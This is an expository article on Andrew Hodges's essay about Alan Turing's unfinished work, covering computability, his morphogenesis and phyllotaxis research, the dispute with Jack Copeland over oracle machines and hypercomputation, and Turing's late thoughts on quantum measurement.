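# Andrew Hodges's essay "What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?"

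## The essay and the work Turing left unfinished

"What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?" is an essay by Andrew Hodges about where Turing's scientific work was heading when he died. Alan Turing (1912–1954) was the British mathematician whose 1936 paper on computable numbers gave computer science its basic definition of computation. During the Second World War he led the attack on the German navy's Enigma cipher, in 1945 he wrote a detailed plan for an electronic computer, and in 1950 he argued that machines would one day think. He died of cyanide poisoning at his home in Cheshire on 7 June 1954, aged 41. He left a half-finished theory of biological growth and some new ideas in physics that survive only in letters and postcards.

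Hodges wrote the biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), but history is not his main occupation. According to *The Once and Future Turing* (Cooper and Hodges, 2016), he works on fundamental physics at Oxford's Mathematical Institute. He is a colleague there of Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who holds that no computer could reproduce human understanding. The connection matters because the essay ends in physics, on questions Penrose had already taken up.

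Two talks led up to the essay. In *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, given to a forum in Hamburg on 6 October 2000, Hodges (2000) said that Turing had been deeply concerned with the issues Penrose later raised. On 28 June 2002, five days after the ninetieth anniversary of Turing's birth, Hodges gave the closing lecture of a "Turing Day" at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In his speaking notes, *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges (2002) admitted that when he described Turing's last work in physics in his biography of Turing, he had not seen how it might bear on whether the mind is computable.

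The printed version came out in 2004 as a chapter of *Alan Turing: Life and Legacy of a Great Thinker*, which Christof Teuscher, the organiser of the Lausanne meeting, edited for Springer. The essay has three parts. Hodges begins with Turing's legacy as it stood in 1954. He then discusses two theses about machines, one from the Princeton logician Alonzo Church and one from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who believes that Turing allowed for machines more powerful than any present computer. The last part is about computability and quantum physics.

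### What "computable" means

All of this depends on an idea from 1936. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether a definite method could decide, for any mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Turing suspected that no such method existed, and to show this he first had to define exactly what a method is.

His answer was an imaginary machine. A Turing machine has an endless paper tape divided into squares and a head that looks at one square at a time. The head can read, erase or print a symbol and move one square left or right. A finite table of instructions determines what the machine does, based only on the symbol in the current square and which of its finitely many internal states it is in. As Hodges explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, the table corresponds to what people now call a program. A very short table (print 1, move right, repeat)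 produces the endless decimal 0.1111…, and a longer one produces the digits of π. Turing called a number computable if some such machine can print it to as many places as one likes.

A table of instructions is a string of symbols, so it can be written on another machine's tape. Turing found tables that let a machine read any other machine's table and do whatever that other machine would have done. A machine with such a table is a universal machine. Programmable computers work on the same principle, because the hardware stays the same and only the program changes.

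There are numbers that none of these machines can compute. Every table is a finite string, so all the tables can be put in a single numbered list. Suppose we keep only the machines that print 0s and 1s forever, and write their outputs in rows, one below another. We can then define a new sequence whose first digit is the opposite of the first digit in row one, whose second digit is the opposite of the second digit in row two, and so on down the diagonal. This sequence differs from every row in at least one place, so no machine prints it, even though its definition is clear.

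A machine cannot follow the recipe because it would have to sort the tables that print for ever from those that stall. If a machine could do this, it could print the diagonal sequence, which would then have to appear among the rows, but it does not. So no Turing machine can do the sorting, and from this Turing derived his negative answer to Hilbert. The same reasoning shows that almost all infinite decimals are uncomputable, since there are only as many machines as whole numbers.

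Strictly, the proof rules out only Turing machines. Ruling out every definite mechanical method also requires the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything such a method can. Church had defined calculability slightly earlier, in a quite different notation, and his definition turned out to cover exactly the same functions. That agreement is good evidence for the thesis, as is Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper. But "definite mechanical method" is an informal notion, and the thesis is not the kind of statement that has an ordinary mathematical proof.

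The essay also refers throughout to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and axioms that an algorithm can list leaves some true arithmetical statement unprovable. A mathematician who trusts the system can apparently see that this statement is true, and Penrose starts from this to argue that the mind is not computable.

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing held that a machine with a fixed, finite store could imitate the relevant action of the brain, and that a suitably programmed digital computer could therefore do it too. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a limited imitation.

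### Turing's work after 1950

Turing had proposals for research in artificial intelligence, and a reader who knows him mainly for that paper might expect this to be the work he left unfinished. In an unpublished report of 1948 he described networks of simple logical components that a trainer could gradually shape to a purpose. He wanted to run these networks as programs, looking in now and then like an "inspector of schools" to see what they had learned. In 1950 he added the idea of building a machine like a child's mind and educating it.

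Yet Hodges (2004), in *Alan Turing*, the short biography that introduces the other papers in Teuscher's volume, remarks that Turing "did very little to follow up these ideas with active research". He had a computer available for such research at Manchester University, and from 1951 he used it to simulate biological growth. He also returned to the quantum mechanics he had read as a student, and in 1953–54 tried to work out a new version of it. He got furthest in biology, the only part of his late work for which there is a finished paper.

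### Morphogenesis

Morphogenesis is the development of pattern and shape in living things. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Turing set out to show how ordinary chemistry could produce it, without any new law of nature. The Royal Society received the paper in November 1951 and the revised text in March 1952, the month a court tried Turing for his relationship with another man.

Turing asks how an early embryo, which is very nearly a uniform sphere of cells, can develop into an animal such as a horse. A perfectly symmetrical sphere that obeys symmetrical laws of reaction and diffusion must stay symmetrical for ever. His answer is that no real embryo is perfectly symmetrical. Molecules move at random, so one cell always has slightly more of some substance than its neighbour. Usually such differences fade, but under the right conditions they grow, and the uniform state breaks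 up into a pattern.

Turing called the substances involved morphogens, or "form producers". They react with one another inside each cell and diffuse from cells with higher concentrations to cells with lower ones. Genes affect the process indirectly, by setting the speeds of the reactions. Diffusion's role in the proposal is odd because diffusion ordinarily evens out concentrations, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. Turing found that it can also upset a balance that the reactions alone would have kept. This effect is now called diffusion-driven instability.

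His smallest example has two cells. Each contains two morphogens, in concentrations X and Y. Reactions in each cell change X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1. X promotes its own production and some of it turns into Y, while Y destroys X and also breaks down on its own. Both have a small constant supply. For each unit of difference in concentration between the cells, X passes through the wall between them at a rate of 0.5 and Y at a rate of 4.5. When X = Y = 1 in both cells, every rate is zero, so the concentrations stay constant.

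First take one cell with the wall sealed. Write x and y for small departures from the balance. They change at the rates

x′ = 5x − 6y
y′ = 6x − 7y

Equations like these have solutions that grow or shrink as e^(λt). Here λ must satisfy λ² + 2λ + 1 = 0, whose roots are both −1. A disturbance may grow briefly, but it then dies out, so the sealed cell is stable.

Now open the wall. The total amounts in the two cells together behave as before, because whatever one cell loses the other gains. For the differences between the cells the leak counts twice, since it lowers one side and raises the other. If u is the difference in X and v the difference in Y, the leak takes 1 from the first coefficient and 9 from the last:

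u′ = 4u − 6v
v′ = 6u − 16v

This time λ² + 12λ − 28 = 0, and the roots are 2 and −14. One combination of differences vanishes almost at once. The other, in which u is three times v, grows as e^(2t).

Turing printed only the growing rate and chose starting values that display it exactly:

| | X, first cell | Y, first cell | X, second cell | Y, second cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
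| Change from reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Change from exchange | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| Net change | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

In each column the net change is away from 1 and equals twice the distance from 1, so the differences double about every 0.35 units of time. At that pace the second cell would run out of X after about 1.4 units, when the simple formulas no longer apply.

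The cause is the gap between the two leak rates. Extra X in the first cell makes extra Y, which would bring X back down if the cell were sealed. But Y leaks through the wall at nine times the rate of X, so it leaves the first cell before it can lower X there and lowers X in the second cell instead. If both substances leaked at 0.5, the growth rates for the differences would both be −2, and the two cells would even out faster than if each were sealed.

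A tissue could hardly stay in such an unstable balance for long, so Turing supposed that it starts out stable and becomes unstable as conditions slowly change, perhaps because the cells grow or the temperature shifts. He compared it to a rod hanging from a point just above its centre of gravity, with a mouse climbing up it. When the mouse gets high enough, the rod begins to swing over.

### From two cells to a plant

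A ring of cells can lose its balance in more ways than a pair can, and Turing distinguished six. The most interesting produces stationary waves of concentration, with peaks evenly spaced round the ring. The reactions and diffusion rates together determine a natural distance between peaks, which he called the chemical wavelength. Dividing the circumference by this wavelength gives the approximate number of peaks. The actual number is a whole number next to that figure, usually the nearest.

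He tried this out on the Manchester computer with a ring of twenty cells, a more plausible set of reactions and random disturbances about as large as the jostling of molecules would produce. The theory gave 3.33 peaks for this ring. When the instability came on slowly, a three-peaked pattern clearly dominated. With what Turing called "quick cooking", three-peaked and four-peaked waves competed, and the pattern was irregular at first but usually settled into three peaks and occasionally into four. Chance could therefore affect the outcome, but only within narrow limits. This is roughly what a theory of embryos needs, because no two embryos start with the same irregularities, yet members of a species still come out much alike.

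The nearest living examples he could find were *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal with about five to ten tentacles in a ring, and woodruff, a plant with whorls of five to nine leaves. When a cut piece of *Hydra* regrows, staining reveals patches around the head end where tentacles will later appear. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Turing called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". He could not identify any actual morphogens. He described the reactions in the two-cell example as imaginary, and said that naming real substances "would settle the matter finally". His mathematics also covered only the onset of a pattern, while departures from uniformity are still small, and he relied on computed examples for the later stages.

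Biologists were slow to take up Turing's model of pattern formation. According to Cooper and Hodges, nobody gave such models serious attention before the 1970s, and computers were not powerful enough for them before the 1990s. In the 1970s Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt used his model to work out how patterns on seashells develop, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *"The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis" (1952), by Alan M. Turing*. The mathematics is no longer in doubt, and the idea is now a standard starting point for discussing how patterns arise unaided in chemistry and biology, but how much of real development works this way remains controversial. *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?*, a commentary published by the Santa Fe Institute's press, mentions a setback in the search for such patterns. The difficulty is still the one Turing named. Equations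 of this type can easily imitate an animal's stripes or spots, but the imitation alone does not show which molecules, if any, are reacting and spreading in the required way.

### Leaves, fir cones and daisies

In his 1952 paper, Turing promised a sequel on leaves that grow in overlapping arrangements rather than in whorls. Botanists call the arrangement of leaves and seeds phyllotaxis. On many plants the leaves, scales or florets form two families of spirals winding in opposite directions, and the numbers of spirals in the two families are very often consecutive in the Fibonacci series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13…, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Turing wanted to derive this pattern from his chemical theory. In November 1952 he wrote to his friend and former student Robin Gandy that he had had "quite a jolly time lecturing on fir cones" in Cambridge.

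The sequel never appeared, but a set of drafts survives at King's College, Cambridge, with some further sheets at Manchester. Jonathan Swinton has catalogued them in *A guide to the Turing morphogenesis papers*. The first part of *The Morphogen Theory of Phyllotaxis* is mostly geometry, and treats the positions of leaves on a stem as a lattice on the surface of a cylinder. In the second part, Turing returns to the reaction-diffusion equations and considers how random disturbances affect them. A separate *Outline of the Development of the Daisy* gives a specific equation for the computer to solve, with notes on choosing its parameters. The papers also include measurements of plant specimens and a photograph of a sunflower head, with a tracing on which the florets are numbered.

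Editing this material has taken decades. N. E. Hoskin typed up the two phyllotaxis drafts after Turing's death, and P. T. Saunders published them with the daisy outline in the *Collected Works* in 1992. For a new edition in 2013, Swinton restored a section on Fibonacci numbers that Saunders had left out. Without it, readers had no definition of ω, the symbol Turing goes on to use for the golden mean (about 1.618). Swinton also put the later daisy pages in a more coherent order and added some that were missing. In his guide, he points out that the supposed third part of the phyllotaxis paper is an account of work by Turing's student Bernard Richards on Radiolaria (single-celled sea creatures), and that the botanist C. W. Wardlaw wrote most of another paper in the 1992 volume.

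In a letter about Turing's obituary, Hoskin credited Turing with showing that a Fibonacci arrangement, if it changes at all, must change into another Fibonacci arrangement. This would help to explain why a growing plant stays in the series once it enters. It leaves open how the plant enters the series, and whether a chemical system of Turing's kind would really produce the spirals. Wardlaw, in his obituary in *Nature*, described Turing as still "hoping to exhibit" the spirals by computer, for the case of a cylinder.

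Gandy had stayed with Turing about a week before Turing died and had heard roughly where the computations stood. He wrote to Max Newman, the Manchester professor who had first taught Turing logic, that he was anxious for the work on the cylinder not to be lost, but he thought Turing's methods were so individual that it would be "almost impossible" for anyone else to carry on. After many years with four of the folders, Swinton concludes that nobody is likely ever to make complete sense of the loose sheets, though he found vital clues to Turing's thinking in some of them.

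## Did Turing foresee machines beyond the Turing machine?

Hodges's dispute with Copeland goes back to Turing's 1939 paper "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", which describes an "oracle" that supplies answers no Turing machine can compute. Copeland believes this made Turing the pioneer of hypercomputation, any supposed process that would compute what no Turing machine can. In his Lausanne notes, Hodges replied that Turing had no such thing in mind. He added that the argument was about "serious money", because Turing's name would lend credibility to a proposed new industry.

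### Oracles and choice machines

The 1939 paper grew out of the PhD thesis that Turing wrote at Princeton under Church. Gödel's theorem shows that some truths cannot be proved within a given formal system. Turing wanted to know how many of these truths a mathematician could recover by adding a strictly limited kind of step that no mechanical rule supplies. The oracle provides steps of this kind.

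An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra operation, calling an oracle. Suppose it has to find out whether some ordinary Turing machine will print digits for ever, which no Turing machine can determine in every case. It writes that machine's number on its tape between special marks and enters a state reserved for calling the oracle. The oracle moves the oracle machine into a state meaning yes or a state meaning no, and the machine then resumes following its table of instructions. Turing wrote only that the oracle works by "some unspecified means" and that it "cannot be a machine".

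Turing introduced the oracle to show that some problems remain unsolvable even with its help. The table of an oracle machine is still a finite string, so we can list all the oracle machines and apply his diagonal argument of 1936 to the list. An oracle machine can determine which ordinary Turing machines print for ever, but the argument shows that none can determine this for all oracle machines. A stronger oracle would solve that problem but leave a harder one unsolved. In the 1940s the American logician Emil Post developed this into a theory of degrees of unsolvability, which ranks problems by whether an oracle for one would solve another, without anyone having to build an oracle.

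Turing had already defined a partly mechanical device in 1936, the choice machine, which stops at certain points until a person decides what it does next. He kept the name "automatic machine" for machines completely controlled by their tables. In his Hamburg talk, Hodges used this distinction to explain why Turing could call oracle machines "a new kind of machine" without thinking of them as something an engineer might build. Like choice machines, they depend at certain points on something outside the mechanism.

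Hodges also points out that Copeland quoted Turing's sentence about the nature of the oracle without the words "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine". This was a bad omission, but the missing words are weaker evidence than Hodges needs. He himself notes that "machine" in this part of the 1939 paper means "Turing machine". If so, Turing may only have meant that the oracle cannot be a Turing machine, which follows at once from what it does and would leave open whether some other device could do the same. The choice machine is better evidence, because it shows that Turing was used to calling something a machine when only part of it was mechanical.

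### Copeland's case

Copeland has often argued his case together with Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher working in New Zealand. In *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2000) start from the oracle machine and say that Turing was the first to investigate machines that can do mathematical tasks too hard for the universal machine. They argue that people have misread the Church–Turing thesis. In their view, Turing and Church claimed only that a universal machine can do whatever a human mathematician can do with pencil and paper by following a method. This is weaker than saying it can do whatever any machine can do, and it "certainly does not rule out the existence of a hypermachine".

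In his biography of Turing, Hodges wrote that Turing had discovered "a universal machine that could take over the work of any machine". Copeland and Proudfoot objected in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1998 that the universal machine can take over the work only of any Turing machine. They described a growing group of researchers, inspired by Turing's 1939 paper, who hoped to build something more powerful than a Turing machine. Hodges's Turing, they wrote, would regard this as "a search for the impossible", but "the real Turing would think differently". Copeland repeated the criticism of Hodges's sentence in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2000.

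In their introduction, they call it "a big if" whether anyone can build a hypermachine, and they say that Turing never explained how an oracle might work.

Their point about human calculators is the strongest part of the case. Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, describes it as the dominant account of what Turing and Church were doing in 1936. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Copeland adds that the agreement between the different definitions of computability does not help his opponents. Those definitions were all meant to capture what a person can calculate by rule, so their agreement is no evidence about what a machine might do. But it does not follow that Turing expected machines to calculate more than a person can by rule.

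### Church's review of 1937

Hodges's main reply rests on Church's review of Turing's paper, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1937, while Turing was with him at Princeton. According to Church, Turing counted a sequence of 0s and 1s as computable if some machine of finite size, with parts of finite size, could write out as many terms as desired. Church described a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions as "a kind of Turing machine". So he began with machines in general and treated the person as one example. In his review of Post on the next page, he referred to computability by "an arbitrary machine".

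In 2002 Hodges argued that Church was too careful a writer to have said this without knowing Turing's views. Church also repeated the description in 1940, when he knew all about oracles. Hodges concluded that the sentence in his biography of Turing fairly described Turing's view in 1936.

Hodges later withdrew part of this. In a paper submitted in 2006 and corrected in 2007, he called Church's summary "curiously inaccurate". Turing had written nothing about the space a machine occupies or the size of its parts. He had started from a person following a rule and argued for his finiteness conditions on that basis. In his encyclopedia entry, Copeland makes the same complaint about Church's review.

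This weakens the 2002 argument considerably. The review is still good evidence of what Church thought, but it is no longer a reliable report of what Turing had written. For Turing's own opinion, Hodges has to rely mostly on Turing's silence. Turing apparently never objected to Church's summary, but leaving his supervisor's review uncorrected does not necessarily mean he agreed with all of it. In his thesis, Turing also described mechanical processes as those that "could be carried out by a machine", and did not mention any disagreement with Church.

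Hodges now thinks that nobody at the time attached much importance to the distinction between a human calculator and an arbitrary machine. This is probably right, and it is a problem for Copeland too, because if Turing gave the distinction little thought, he is unlikely to have worded his definition carefully to leave room for stronger machines.

### Turing's classification of machines, and Gandy's

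Turing gave his only systematic account of machines in his 1948 report on intelligent machinery. He separated "controlling" machines, which handle information, from "active" ones such as a bulldozer, and discrete machines from continuous ones such as a telephone. He also allowed for machines with a random element. Hodges points out that this classification doesn't include oracles. If Turing had thought of an oracle machine as a possible piece of equipment, this was the natural place to say so. But he was writing for the National Physical Laboratory about practical prospects, and may have had no reason to mention a device from pure logic.

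Copeland also cites the letter Robin Gandy wrote to Newman after Turing's death as evidence that Turing felt people had overlooked his 1939 ideas. Hodges agrees that Turing felt this, but says the full passage is about advanced work in mathematical logic and does not mention building anything.

In a 1980 paper, Gandy asked what any discrete, deterministic machine could calculate, including one whose parts all work at once. He assumed that the parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size, that they come in a limited number of types, and that signals cannot exceed some maximum speed. Under these conditions, only a limited neighbourhood can affect each part in a single step, and there are finitely many kinds of neighbourhood. A finite table can therefore list what happens in each kind, and a Turing machine can apply the table to one part after another. The Turing machine may be far slower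 than the original machine, but it gets the same results.

For Hodges this supports Church's assumption that whatever is mechanical is computable. He adds that Gandy, as Turing's disciple, never thought of counting an oracle as a machine. But the paper also partly supports Copeland. Gandy distinguished the claim about machines, which he called "Thesis M", from Turing's thesis about people, and thought Thesis M needed its own argument. He also excluded analogue machines, which work with continuously varying quantities, and the oracle that Copeland and Proudfoot proposed is one of these. As a further gap, Copeland mentions a computer described by István Németi and his colleagues, which would use the effect of gravity on time to solve problems no Turing machine can. They maintain that it conflicts with no accepted scientific principle.

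In his encyclopaedia entry *Turing*, Hodges (2002) calls it "a serious (and unanswered) question" whether physical objects always behave computably. He objects to the claim that Turing had already answered it in Copeland's favour.

### The infinite store and the random element

Copeland also found an uncomputable machine in Turing's 1950 paper. In the *Journal of Philosophy* he gave the example of a digital computer with an infinite store and what Turing calls a "random element". He wrote that no universal machine could calculate its behaviour, and that Hodges had overlooked this.

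Hodges is right about the store, which is just the endless tape that every Turing machine has. At any moment the machine has used only a finite stretch of the tape and the rest is blank, so the tape contains no hidden answers.

Copeland also accused Hodges of leaving out a crucial condition, Turing's remark that a table can describe a discrete machine provided the machine has only finitely many possible states. Hodges replies that Turing was discussing machines without a tape, whose whole memory counts as part of their state. A machine with a tape can fail to meet this condition and still be an ordinary Turing machine.

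Turing's random element was to come from instructions that call for something like the throw of a die, and he added that the digits of π could produce a similar effect. Those digits are computable, so Hodges takes the random element to involve nothing beyond computability. That is a reasonable reading of what Turing needed. He was arguing that a computer could imitate a brain, and a good substitute for chance would be enough for that, even though it would not be truly random.

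Copeland has a point about the mathematics. If you toss a fair coin for ever and write down the results as 0s and 1s, the probability that they match any given sequence for the first *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the probability of matching the whole sequence is zero. There are only as many computable sequences as whole numbers, and the sum of that many zeros is still zero. So with probability 1, the coin produces a sequence that no Turing machine can print.

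The sequence of coin tosses does not, however, answer any question we might want to ask. Suppose we number all computer programs and use toss *n* to guess whether program *n* will ever halt, the standard example of an uncomputable problem. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so the chance that the first thirty are all right is roughly one in a billion, and we can't tell from the sequence which guesses to trust.

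Hodges suspects that some of the confusion between randomness and oracles comes from Ω, a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Its digits are as patternless as coin tosses, but unlike coin tosses they encode the answers to an infinite list of mathematical questions. Turing did mention a machine whose output would be uncomputable if it used real randomness, but he never connected it with oracles. Randomness would not let the machine answer questions as an oracle does.

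### Why a physical oracle needs infinite precision

The public version of the claim appeared in Scientific American's *Alan Turing's Forgotten Ideas in Computer Science* (1999), whose subtitle credited Turing with anticipating "hypercomputation". Copeland and Proudfoot suggested in the article an oracle made from a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. If the exact charge were the right uncomputable number, its binary digits would list the answers to the halting problem, and one could read them by measuring the charge.

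It is easier to see what this would take with a length. Imagine a rod shorter than a metre, and write its length in metres as a binary fraction. Let the *n*th digit be 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it does not. Each further digit requires us to distinguish a length half as large as the one before:

| Digit to be read | Length to distinguish |
|---|---|
| 10th | about a millimetre |
| 33rd | about the width of an atom |
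| 117th | less than 10⁻³⁵ metres |

The last of these is below the Planck length, where standard physical theory implies that distance cannot be measured. So at best, we could use the rod to learn about 116 programs. The example in *Scientific American* required an accuracy of one part in 2 to the power 8,735,439.

Even 116 correct answers would not amount to hypercomputation, since an ordinary Turing machine can have any 116 digits written into its table. If we replace all the later digits of an uncomputable number with zeros, we get a computable number that we could not distinguish from the original by measuring to 116 digits. The same holds for any finite number of digits, so hypercomputation would require an infinitely precise measurement.

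In *Machines and Oracles*, Hodges called the proposal "ludicrous". He pointed out that electric charge comes in whole units, so counting it gives an integer. He also asked how anyone could verify the oracle's answers. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program never halts.

A biased coin has the same problem. In 1956 a group that included Claude Shannon proved that a machine using a coin that lands heads with probability α can compute everything that is computable given the digits of α. If α is uncomputable, the machine can compute things that no Turing machine can. But estimating *n* binary digits of α takes on the order of 4ⁿ tosses, or about a trillion for twenty digits, and the bias must stay constant throughout.

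Copeland's encyclopedia entry gives an example that depends on speed instead. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on a reserved square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 only if the program halts. After two moments the square holds the correct answer. Copeland uses this only to show that such a machine is conceivable if we ignore the laws of physics. Hodges answers that "accelerated" is far too mild a word, because a world with such a machine would allow any computation in as short a time as one liked.

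The rod and the accelerating machine could each fit into a finite space and have parts of finite size, so neither clearly breaks Church's conditions of 1937. Hodges therefore thinks it reasonable to extend the conditions to also rule out unlimited speed, precision and density of data.

The American logician Martin Davis, who gave the opening talk at Lausanne, also discussed infinite precision there. *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (Davis 2004), his chapter in the same volume as Hodges's essay, dismisses hypercomputation as a myth. Davis is more tentative about the mind. He sees every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms, and regards it as unknown whether they do anything else, though Occam's razor favours the simpler view that they do not. In a later paper he rejected hypercomputation on the ground that "all that we experience is finite". Hodges does not go that far, because everyday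 experience cannot settle the fundamental physics of space, time and matter.

### Copeland's later position

In the current version of his encyclopedia entry, revised in December 2023, Copeland relies on Turing's own usage. In 1947 Turing explained that by a "machine process" he meant one that "the type of machine I was considering" in 1936 could carry out. So when Turing wrote a year later that a single universal machine would make it unnecessary to have "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs", he was talking about Turing machines. Copeland says it is "unknown" whether Turing believed that a universal machine could match every physically possible machine, and that there is "no textual evidence" that he did. He says the same of Church.

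This is a good answer to anyone who claims that Turing ruled out hypermachines. But if Turing's opinion is unknown, there is also no basis for the 1998 suspicion that "the real Turing" would have sided with the people trying to build them. In his postwar writing, Turing instead kept asking whether machines could do as much as minds, and argued that computable processes would be enough. Hodges finds only one sentence in all of Turing's work that suggests something physical might be beyond a Turing machine. It comes from a 1951 radio talk and concerns quantum mechanics.

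## Turing's late work on quantum measurement

The sentence in the 1951 radio talk goes back to physics that Turing learnt as a teenager. He read Arthur Eddington's popular account of quantum theory with his close friend Christopher Morcom, who died in February 1930, aged 18. In 1932 Turing chose John von Neumann's new book on the mathematical foundations of quantum mechanics as a school prize. Hodges builds the last part of his Lausanne lecture on that book's distinction between two ways a quantum state can change.

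### Unitary evolution and reduction

Some measurements always find an atom in one of two states, A or B. Before such a measurement, quantum theory gives the atom an amplitude for each state. In simple cases, each amplitude is an ordinary number whose square is the probability of finding the atom in that state. If the amplitudes are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64.

While nobody measures the atom, its amplitudes change smoothly, and their present values determine their later ones. This is unitary evolution, or U. Reduction, or R, happens when someone measures the atom. If they find it in A, the amplitude for A becomes 1 and the amplitude for B becomes 0, so an immediate second measurement gives A again. The theory gives the probability of each result but no way to calculate which one will occur.

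The theory also doesn't specify which physical processes count as measurements. A measuring device consists of atoms, which ought to follow U like any others. But if the device followed U, an atom with amplitudes for both A and B would leave the device with amplitudes for both readings, and we only ever see one. Hodges points out in his encyclopedia entry that physicists still have no agreed theory of when or how reduction occurs. Aaronson (2013) writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that von Neumann's book was also famous for the view that reduction ultimately involves the experimenter's mental state.

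### "Nature of Spirit"

In about April 1932, while staying with Morcom's family, Turing wrote a short essay called "Nature of Spirit". The full text is in the Old Shirburnian Society's *Alan Turing and the ‘Nature of Spirit’*. He began with the old belief that complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would let us predict its whole future. He wrote that this fails for atoms and electrons because our instruments are made of them too, so physics no longer shows that our actions are predestined. He thought that the will determines what atoms do in a small part of the brain, or perhaps all over it, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. In his view, other atoms probably obey the same law but seem to move by chance because they have no amplifier.

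Much of Turing's essay is about what happens to the spirit after death, and he was still grieving when he wrote it. But he was already looking for a law to govern events that quantum theory treated as random. Hodges presumes that Turing later changed his mind about the will, since he tried so hard to do without it in his post-war work.

Daylight (2023), in *True Turing*, suggests instead that Turing was an idealist before and after the war, influenced by Eddington and other Cambridge thinkers, and never believed that his automatic machines fully described the real world. The 1932 essay fits this view well, but the 1950 paper is harder to reconcile with it, because Turing argued there that we could never be sure human behaviour lacks complete laws. His example was a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. The program followed fixed rules,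 but he defied anyone to predict from its replies what it would do next.

### Prediction in 1950 and 1951

Turing's views on predicting a brain come from two passages in the 1950 paper and one sentence in the radio talk.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first contrasted the universe with "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. In the universe, tiny differences can grow enormously. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. This does not happen in a discrete-state machine, so knowing its present state fairly accurately lets us predict its later states fairly accurately.

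Later in the paper he considered the objection that the nervous system is not a machine of this kind, since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows. He replied with the example of a differential analyser, which calculates with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value of π the analyser would print. But it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

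Turing used the avalanche to describe the universe as a whole. His reply about the nervous system depends only on what an interrogator could detect, and in it he openly gives up exact prediction. In his 2007 paper, Hodges conflates these passages and takes the avalanche to be Turing's reason for treating the brain as effectively discrete.

Prediction plays a larger part in the BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing repeated his argument that a suitably programmed computer could imitate a brain by calculating what the brain would do, and then listed its assumptions. The brain must be more like a calculator than a bulldozer, and the computer must be fast enough and have enough storage, probably at least a hundred times as much as the Manchester machine. The brain's behaviour must also be "in principle predictable by calculation". Turing admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation,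 and added that Eddington had argued from quantum indeterminacy that such prediction was impossible even in theory.

Copeland, who published the talk and drew attention to this sentence, suggested a link with oracles, which Turing does not mention there. Hodges regards the sentence as a change from Turing's view in 1950. In Lausanne, Hodges added that here, unlike elsewhere, Turing did not offer a computable imitation of randomness as good enough. That is true only of the sentence, not the whole talk. When Turing came to free will, he suggested making a machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but then said this was "not really even necessary", because it is easy to design machines that seem random to anyone who doesn't know how they work. Radium decays by a quantum process, so Turing was setting quantum chance aside minutes after he had raised it as a difficulty.

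Aaronson sees no contradiction between the 1950 paper and the talk if we distinguish simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass Turing's test. He knows of no place where Turing draws this distinction explicitly, but it makes sense of both texts and makes the difficulty smaller than Hodges suggests. Quantum indeterminacy might prevent a computer from predicting what a particular person will do next, but the computer could still choose among possible actions with the right probabilities, as in the example of π.

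### "A new Quantum Mechanics"

Turing was still thinking about Eddington in early 1952. The King's College Cambridge catalogue describes a letter (*AMT/K/1/80*) in which he discussed Robin Gandy's essay on Eddington, though his worry there was about the word "structure". In a letter of 1953 or 1954 he told Gandy that his attempt at "a new Quantum Mechanics" was not succeeding, and invited him to come the following week and put it right. Hodges, who quotes the letter most fully in his Hamburg talk, thinks it was perhaps partly a joke.

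The rest of the evidence comes from Gandy's letter to Newman after Turing's death. Turing had spent some of the spring of 1954 on the new theory, and Gandy remembered him at his "most lively and inventive". Turing had told him that quantum theorists always seemed to want infinitely many dimensions, and that he meant to manage with "about 100 or so". Each dimension here is a separate amplitude, not a direction in space, and the standard theory uses infinitely many to describe even one moving particle. At seventeen, Turing had assured his mother that Schrödinger did not believe there were really about 10⁷⁰ dimensions.

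Hodges takes the remark as a hint that Turing wanted a more finite theory. Such a theory would have made calculations easier, but it would not have removed chance. We can't predict what a measurement will give even for the two-state atom, which has only two dimensions.

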